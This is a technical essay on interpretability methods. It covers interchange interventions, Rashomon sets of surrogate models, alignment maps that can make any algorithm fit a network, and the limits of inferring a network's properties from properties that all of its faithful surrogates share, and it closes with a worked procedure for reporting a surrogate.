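| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 | $X$ |

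Only {A, B} is right every time. The choice of intervention matters, though, because an analyst who switches off only one part at a time sees the output stay the same in both cases and could easily conclude that neither part does anything.

To set $A$ to 1 while $X = 0$, one can run the network on $X = 1$, record the value of $A$, then run it on $X = 0$ and insert the recorded value. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the explanation predicts. The inserted value is always one that $A$ takes in normal operation, but its combination with the network's other values may be new. For example, $A$ and $B$ are perfectly correlated in normal operation, and the swap makes them differ.

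Setting $B$ to 1 exposes the circuit {A} most directly because it changes a part the circuit leaves out. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues found such checks essential. They collected ten simulated systems with known correct explanations, from predators and prey to a classic microprocessor, and tested more than 30 ways of scoring an explanation. They also built six small cases in which an incorrect explanation was hard to tell from the correct one. Only the scores that included interventions on left-out parts detected all six errors, while interchange accuracy detected two.

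### When more queries must help

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also gives a general result. Let $Z(\mu)$ be the set of surrogates that answer every query in a collection $\mu$ exactly. If a larger collection $\mu'$ includes all of those queries, then

$$Z(\mu') \subseteq Z(\mu).$$

A surrogate that matches the network on every query in the larger collection also matches it on every query in the smaller one, so extra queries can remove exact fits but never add any. In the two-pathway example, the extra queries reduce the number of exact fits from three to one.

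The result is much less helpful when no surrogate is exact, because extra queries can then increase the number of best fits. This can happen in the earlier example of the majority vote of three inputs, with trees limited to one question. If the analyst queries only inputs where $x_1 = x_2$, the trees that copy $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both perfect, and the tree that copies $x_3$ is right half the time. Adding the remaining inputs brings back the three-way tie at 75%, so there are now three best fits instead of two, and none is exact.

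Easy queries can also enlarge a Rashomon set. If an analyst doubles the number of queries by adding ones that every surrogate answers correctly, the differences in average error halve, and more surrogates fall within a fixed tolerance. The analyst can avoid this by separately reporting results on queries where the surrogates disagree.

### Finding the right intervention in a large network

Which interventions to try is obvious in the two-pathway example but not in a large network, partly because a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the search for separating interventions an open problem. GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 groups of three, and an analyst would still have to choose the prompts and the values to insert.

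Separating the candidates remains difficult even when the list of them is complete. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any intervention below a given cost separates them is NP-complete, even for simple models with yes-or-no variables. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case.

Random interventions are the fallback, and they work well unless the error is rare. If an explanation is wrong for 1% of interventions, it takes about 300 random ones to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake. If it is wrong for 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues confirmed this pattern in transformers built to run a known program, where the number of interventions needed depended mainly on how rare the error was, not on how complex the network was.

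### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Interchange tests become less strict when the analyst can also choose which parts of the network to test. To test whether a network runs an algorithm, the analyst must specify which part of the network holds each variable. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue. Training adjusts the map so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

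*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that performs the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can still lead to every output. An algorithm can then pass because of computation in the map rather than in the network. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can look up the algorithm's answer and choose activations that make the network give it.

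In practice, the map can fit even networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights on completing a sentence with the right name. With a flexible map, the models reached 100% interchange accuracy for an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. On a different task, a small network with random weights reached over 80% interchange accuracy.

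The analyst has made the queries stricter but has also allowed a far larger class of explanations, which can cancel the effect of the stricter queries. Even simple matching between variables and neurons leaves some ambiguity, since Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms that both passed perfectly on one small XOR network.

Testing on new cases helps. The flexible maps scored poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. Another remedy is to allow only linear maps, whose accuracy followed the language model's performance much more closely during training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this restriction. It reports that small networks trained on artificial tasks can store variables non-linearly, but no pretrained large language model was known to use such a variable.

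Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a made-up grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent model of English follows this rule, but the activations contain one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb as the rule predicts.

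The same thing happened with a much more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry a one. A linear map passed the interchange test, but when the researchers removed both directions it used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is good evidence that the model doesn't add by storing the carry in those directions, but it isn't conclusive, because another part of the model might have taken over. In the two-pathway network, for example, removing $A$ changes no answers, although $A$ is half of the mechanism.

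Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore also looked at how the directions were arranged. For the made-up rule and the carried one, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output, but the two could line up for ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform.

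## What properties shared by all faithful surrogates show about the network

Even after an analyst has questioned the network, several surrogates may still match it about equally well. A natural next step is to look for what they have in common. If every faithful surrogate relies on income, the network presumably relies on income too. Ranges of reliance and partial orders both lead readers towards this argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

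1. The list contains every surrogate in the chosen class whose fidelity is within the tolerance of the best.
2. Every surrogate on the list has a certain property.
3. Therefore the network has that property.

An exact algorithm such as TreeFARMS can list every near-optimal tree, and an analyst can then check whether all of them share a property. Even if they do, the network may not have that property, because it is not one of the trees. For example, the four near-optimal trees for the loan network all use exactly two facts about an applicant because the analyst allowed only two questions per path, but the network uses four facts.

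To infer that the network has a property because all the faithful surrogates share it, we must also assume that at least one of them agrees with the network about that property. Fisher and colleagues had to assume this about race and sex when they used surrogates to study COMPAS. No such assumption is needed for an identified quantity, because every mechanism compatible with the evidence agrees on it and the true mechanism is one of them. But a readable class of surrogates usually leaves out the network's own function.

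### A property that every surrogate shares and the network lacks

Suppose a network computes

$$f = x_1 + 0.2\,x_2x_3,$$

where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. An analyst fits additive surrogates, which add up a separate effect for each input. With only two possible values per input, every such surrogate has the form $c + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + a_3x_3$. Its mean squared error is

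$$c^2 + (1-a_1)^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + 0.04.$$

The best additive surrogate is therefore $x_1$ alone. The variance of $f$ is 1.04, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.04/1.04$, or about 0.96.

With a tolerance of 0.01 in $R^2$, the weight on $x_2$ has a magnitude of at most about 0.10, so flipping $x_2$ changes a surrogate's output by at most about 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.001, the output changes by at most about 0.06. So $x_2$ has little effect in any surrogate in the Rashomon set. But flipping $x_2$ always changes the network's output by 0.4. The output rises if the flip makes $x_2$ and $x_3$ equal and falls if it makes them different. These changes average to zero, and an additive surrogate can represent only the average.

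Neither a smaller tolerance nor more data helps. At a tolerance of zero, $x_1$ is the only surrogate left, so the task is identifiable, but its unique answer is still wrong about $x_2$. This is misspecification, one of the four failure modes described in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) likewise points out that, for models of data, even infinite data will not lead to the truth if it lies outside the model class.

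Whether the mistake matters depends on which output the analyst wants to explain. If a bank approves everyone with a positive score, the decision depends only on $x_1$. If it instead requires a score above 1, it approves only applicants with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = x_3$, and flipping $x_2$ changes the decision for half of all applicants.

### The same dispute about scientific models

Scientists who work with simplified models have long used a similar argument. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that each simplify it differently. A result common to all of them probably does not come from any single simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," a claim that *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) examines critically. Philosophers call the method robustness analysis. According to *Grounds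 for trust* (2019), its core assumption is that a property shared by a sufficiently varied set of models very likely belongs to the real phenomenon.

The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 to inferring that a result is true because different models agree on it. As *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022) explains, they accept the inference if we know that one of the models is true. If we know that all the models are false, they regard agreement as no evidence at all. For example, population models in which natural selection is the only force acting on population size all predict an infinite population. Orzack and Sober also see no reason to trust agreement if we don't know whether any of the models is true. In this last case, *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* allows more confidence when the models are mature, independent and well studied.

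Surrogates with any remaining error are all false in this sense, and they are not very independent either, because members of one Rashomon set share a model class, inputs and a teacher. Harris's main example helps show which agreements deserve trust. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes the readings. No similar causal link connects a real ecosystem to the conclusions of several ecological models.

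Agreement among faithful surrogates can reflect the network or only the form the surrogates share. The network's outputs determine the fitted weight on $x_1$, so agreement about that weight is evidence about the network. But additive surrogates cannot represent an interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$, so their agreement that there is none is not evidence that the network lacks one.

Relaxing the shared assumption can reveal such a limit. *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* describes a measurement of the universe's expansion rate from light that galaxies bend on its way to us. The result, about 73 kilometers per second per megaparsec, agreed with a method based on quite different physics. When astronomers added more galaxies and stopped assuming a particular distribution of mass within them, the estimate fell to about 67, with a much larger margin of error. The earlier agreement had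 not revealed how much the result depended on that assumption.

Philosophers disagree about whether agreement among models is evidence for what the models agree on. *When Climate Models Agree* (2022) concludes that the arguments it considers do not show that a prediction is likely to be true when present-day climate models agree on it. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) lists both critics and defenders of such inferences. One defender, Michael Weisberg, replies that the modelling framework has its own empirical support. An analyst of a network can get that kind of support for a class of surrogates by measuring their error on inputs that bear on the claim.

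### When the inference holds

If the surrogate class contains the network's function, any property shared by all faithful surrogates is also a property of the network. This is because the network has zero error as its own surrogate, so it belongs to the Rashomon set at any tolerance.

If the analyst in the example allows products of two inputs, the best surrogate is $f$ itself, with an $R^2$ of 1. At a tolerance of 0.01, the weight on $x_2x_3$ lies between about 0.10 and 0.30, so every surrogate in the set contains the interaction. The set first includes a surrogate without it at a tolerance of about 0.038.

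The surrogates have to match the network on the inputs that the claim is about. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ were always equal in the data, their product would always be 1, and the additive surrogate $x_1 + 0.2$ would match the network perfectly on that data. Yet the effect of flipping $x_2$ depends on $x_3$ in the network, but not in any additive surrogate.

The inference can also hold without an exact match, provided that the remaining error is too small to hide the effect. Let $g$ be a surrogate and $x'$ the input $x$ with $x_2$ flipped. The change in the network's output is

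$$h(x)-h(x') = [h(x)-g(x)] + [g(x)-g(x')] + [g(x')-h(x')].$$

The middle term is the change in the surrogate's output, and the other two are the surrogate's errors before and after the flip. Write $D_h$ and $D_g$ for the root-mean-square changes in the network's and the surrogate's outputs, and $e$ for the surrogate's root-mean-square error. If the flipped inputs have the same distribution as the originals, then

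$$D_g - 2e \;\le\; D_h \;\le\; D_g + 2e.$$

The surrogate $x_1$ has an error $e$ of 0.2, and flipping $x_2$ does not change its output. By the formula, the network's output can then change by up to 0.4, and it does change by exactly 0.4. An $R^2$ of 0.96 is therefore too low to show that $x_2$ is unimportant. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1, the surrogate would need an $R^2$ of about 0.998.

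The formula also supports positive claims. Flipping $x_1$ changes the surrogate's output by 2, so it must change the network's by between 1.6 and 2.4. One surrogate is enough to show this, because the guarantee depends on the size of the error, not on how many surrogates agree. If the flipped inputs are unusual, the analyst must measure the error on them separately and replace $2e$ with the sum of the errors before and after the flip.

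A similar limit applies to labels. If a surrogate ignores a variable and disagrees with the network on a share $\delta$ of inputs, changing that variable can alter the network's label for at most $2\delta$ of inputs. The surrogate's label stays the same, so whenever the network's label changes, the surrogate must disagree with the network either before or after the change. The income tree for the loan network ignores savings and has $\delta = 0.134$, so scrambling savings could change at most 27% of the network's decisions, and it actually changes about 16%.

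### What fidelity guarantees about a group

People often want to know how a network treats a particular group, and high overall fidelity guarantees much less about this than it may seem to. Suppose the group makes up a share $p$ of the inputs, and the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share $\delta$ of all inputs. The two positive rates within the group can differ only where the labels differ, so

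$$\big|P(g=1\mid\text{group}) - P(h=1\mid\text{group})\big| \;\le\; P(g\ne h\mid\text{group}) \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{p}.$$

The last step assumes the worst case, where every disagreement falls within the group. If fidelity is 92% and the group makes up a fifth of the inputs, the limit is $0.08/0.2 = 0.40$.

Suppose a network approves 60% of majority applicants but only 20% of minority applicants, who make up a fifth of the total. A surrogate could copy every decision about the majority and approve an extra 40% of the minority. It would then approve 60% of both groups and still have 92% fidelity. Someone reading the surrogate would see equal approval rates, although the network's rates differ by 40 percentage points.

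The table gives the largest possible difference between the surrogate's and the network's positive rates.

| Overall fidelity | Group is half of inputs | Group is a fifth | Group is a twentieth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 92% | 0.16 | 0.40 | no limit |
| 96% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Real surrogates usually spread their errors more evenly. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity by sex or race on four data sets covering income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and was up to 21% lower than average for disadvantaged groups. Giving the groups more equal weight when fitting the surrogate reduced the gaps in some cases but did not eliminate them.

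For two groups, the surrogate's gap in positive rates minus the network's gap exactly equals the difference between the groups' average errors, where an error counts as +1 if the surrogate predicts "yes" and the network predicts "no", and −1 if the reverse. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a surrogate can have low fidelity for a group and still match the network's positive rate for that group.

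An analyst who can query the network doesn't need either result, because they can count its approvals in each group directly. The bound matters most to someone, such as a customer or a regulator, who receives only a surrogate and one overall fidelity figure.

### Objections to looking for shared properties

Faithful surrogates may have very little in common, but they often agree on weaker statements. The four loan trees do not agree on any single fact about an applicant that matters, yet all four approve applicants who have a high income, a steady job, large savings and a guarantor, and refuse applicants who have none of these. Both statements are true of the network. Similarly, the sum of two correlated weights can be almost fixed even when the individual weights vary, and the space that a group of unstable SAE features occupies can recur even when the individual features do not.

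Fidelity alone would not have guaranteed the two statements about loans. Each tree is wrong about at least 13.4% of applicants. Applicants with all four advantages make up about 2.6% of the total and those with none about 12.9%, so a tree could have been wrong about everyone in either group. Two queries to the network confirm both statements. Shared properties are often most useful as hypotheses that are easy to test.

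A related objection is that the result depends on the tolerance and the class. The tolerance is easier to deal with, because raising it can only add surrogates, and an analyst can report the tolerance at which each statement fails. The class is harder, because enlarging it can reverse a conclusion. With additive surrogates and a tolerance of 0.01, for example, every member of the set gives $x_2$ almost no weight. If the analyst also allows products, the best $R^2$ rises to 1, the surrogate $x_1$ drops out of the set, and every member contains the interaction.

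A fixed ceiling on the error avoids such reversals. Laberge and colleagues note that a Rashomon set can be empty if the threshold is low enough, which is possible only if the threshold is not set relative to the best model. With a fixed ceiling, enlarging the class keeps all the old members of the Rashomon set and may add new ones, so it can remove shared properties but not create them. Suppose the analyst accepts any squared error up to 0.05, or an $R^2$ of at least about 0.95. The larger class's Rashomon set then contains both $x_1$ and $f$, and the analyst can conclude neither that $x_2$ is negligible nor that it interacts with $x_3$.

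Sampling from a Rashomon set can also miss exceptions. If 10,000 trees drawn at random from the set all use income, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of the set does not. In a set of a trillion trees, that could still be 300 million exceptions. Widening the tolerance, as Fisher and colleagues do to allow for small samples of inputs, doesn't help if the search misses the exceptional surrogates. It is better to minimise reliance on income among all surrogates that are faithful enough. If an exact solver finds that the minimum is above zero, every such surrogate in the class uses income.

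### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Realists about mechanisms hold that a network runs one particular algorithm, which an explanation should describe. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say the field looks for causal, falsifiable accounts of a model's internal mechanisms. They add that the best account depends on the concepts its reader already has and on the reader's purpose. For example, a reader who wants to make a crude intervention needs less detail than one who wants to guarantee the model's performance.

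For a realist, a large Rashomon set means that the evidence is not yet sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents identifiability as a precondition for realist claims, since anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. This seems right, but the realist need not give up. For example, the network with two identical pathways has one complete description, which we can find by intervening on the network but not from its outputs alone.

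In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) favour a more modest realism about structure, in which an explanation captures the relations that stay the same across all the descriptions the evidence allows. They compare a magnetised iron filing with an ordinary one, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, what an analyst can learn about a network depends on how they can interact with it. This position fits properties shared by all faithful surrogates well, as long as the network itself is among the descriptions being compared.

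Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute about a method for locating variables in a network. Critics argued that the method's interventions could work by activating normally dormant pathways, and its defenders replied that the explanation still allowed prediction and control. Biecek and Samek (2024) go further in *Explain to Question not to Justify* and call the idea of a "true explanation" an illusion. They point out that some decisions may have several equally valid explanations, and would judge a method by its measurable benefit.

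Surrogates that predict equally well can differ greatly in their value for control, so pragmatism does not make the Rashomon set harmless. The surrogate $x_1$ always comes within 0.2 of the network's output, but someone who wants to raise that output from 0.8 to 1.2 has to flip $x_2$ or $x_3$, and the surrogate includes neither. Joshi and colleagues similarly reply to pragmatists that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the test and then fail in use.

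Other researchers choose between equally faithful explanations by their virtues. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, to fruitfulness and to being "hard to vary". An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would make it fail as an explanation. They argue that such virtues tend to lead towards the truth.

A Rashomon set can be used to measure how hard an explanation is to vary. For the teacher $x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.99, the separate weights can vary much more than their sum, so this criterion favours the claim about the sum. Simplicity is a less reliable way to choose between explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node justifies dismissing a completely different circuit, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. In the additive example, the simplest faithful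 surrogate leaves out the interaction.

Rudin would avoid the problem by using an interpretable model instead of the network. When noise lets many models predict about equally well, some of them will be simple if a simple class can approximate the more complex one closely enough. People can then use a simple model without losing accuracy, and its structure shows exactly how it reaches each decision. Vidal and Ferry likewise see the Rashomon effect as an opportunity to choose an accurate model that people can inspect.

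Replacing a network may be easier than explaining it, because a replacement only has to predict noisy outcomes about as well as the network does, while a surrogate has to reproduce the network's own outputs, including its mistakes. A shallow tree might therefore predict defaults about as well as a credit-scoring network but still explain that network poorly.

Rudin's argument depends on having a good interpretable model, though, and some tasks have no small model that performs as well as a large network. An auditor of a network already in use also needs to know what that network does. Biecek and Samek warn that even a model with ten parameters can be hard to analyse, so using a tree or a linear model does not guarantee understanding. Where a good interpretable model exists, Rudin's advice is the most convincing of these positions, because the model is its own explanation.

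### How to report a surrogate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state what they are explaining, how much error remains, which other explanations fit and how far their claim extends. The following procedure applies this advice to surrogates.

1. State the class of surrogates, the inputs and the tolerance. Someone can choose all three so that a favoured explanation wins, and readers can notice this only if the report includes them.
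2. Refit the surrogate on new samples, with different seeds and with at least one other algorithm or penalty. List the whole Rashomon set if possible. Otherwise, search it for exceptions to each claim.
3. Report the error of the best surrogate, both overall and for each group that a claim mentions. If the claim is about changing an input, report the error on changed inputs too.
4. Report the range of each weight or reliance across the set, and the tolerance at which each claim stops being true of every member.
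5. If the claim is that training taught the network something, repeat the analysis on copies with random weights. With $B$ copies, the p-value is one plus the number of copies that score at least as well as the real network, divided by $B + 1$. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.
6. Assert a property of the network only if it is true of every surrogate in the set and the remaining error is too small to hide an exception, or if direct queries confirm it.

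The wording of the claim also needs care. Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Some of this reflects conventional wording, because Joshi and colleagues treated common verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims. "A surrogate without $x_2$ has an $R^2$ of 0.96" is safer than "the network ignores $x_2$".

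For the network $x_1 + 0.2x_2x_3$, a report might read as follows. The surrogates are additive, the inputs are all eight combinations in equal proportion, and the tolerance is 0.01 in $R^2$. The best surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.96. Across the set, the weight on $x_1$ ranges from 0.90 to 1.10, and the weights on $x_2$ and $x_3$ range from −0.10 to 0.10. Flipping $x_1$ changes the network's output by between 1.6 and 2.4. Flipping $x_2$ could change it by as much as 0.4, so the surrogates do not show that $x_2$ is unimportant. Two queries show that $x_2$ does affect the output, since the network outputs 1.2 when all three inputs are 1 and 0.8 when $x_2$ alone is −1.
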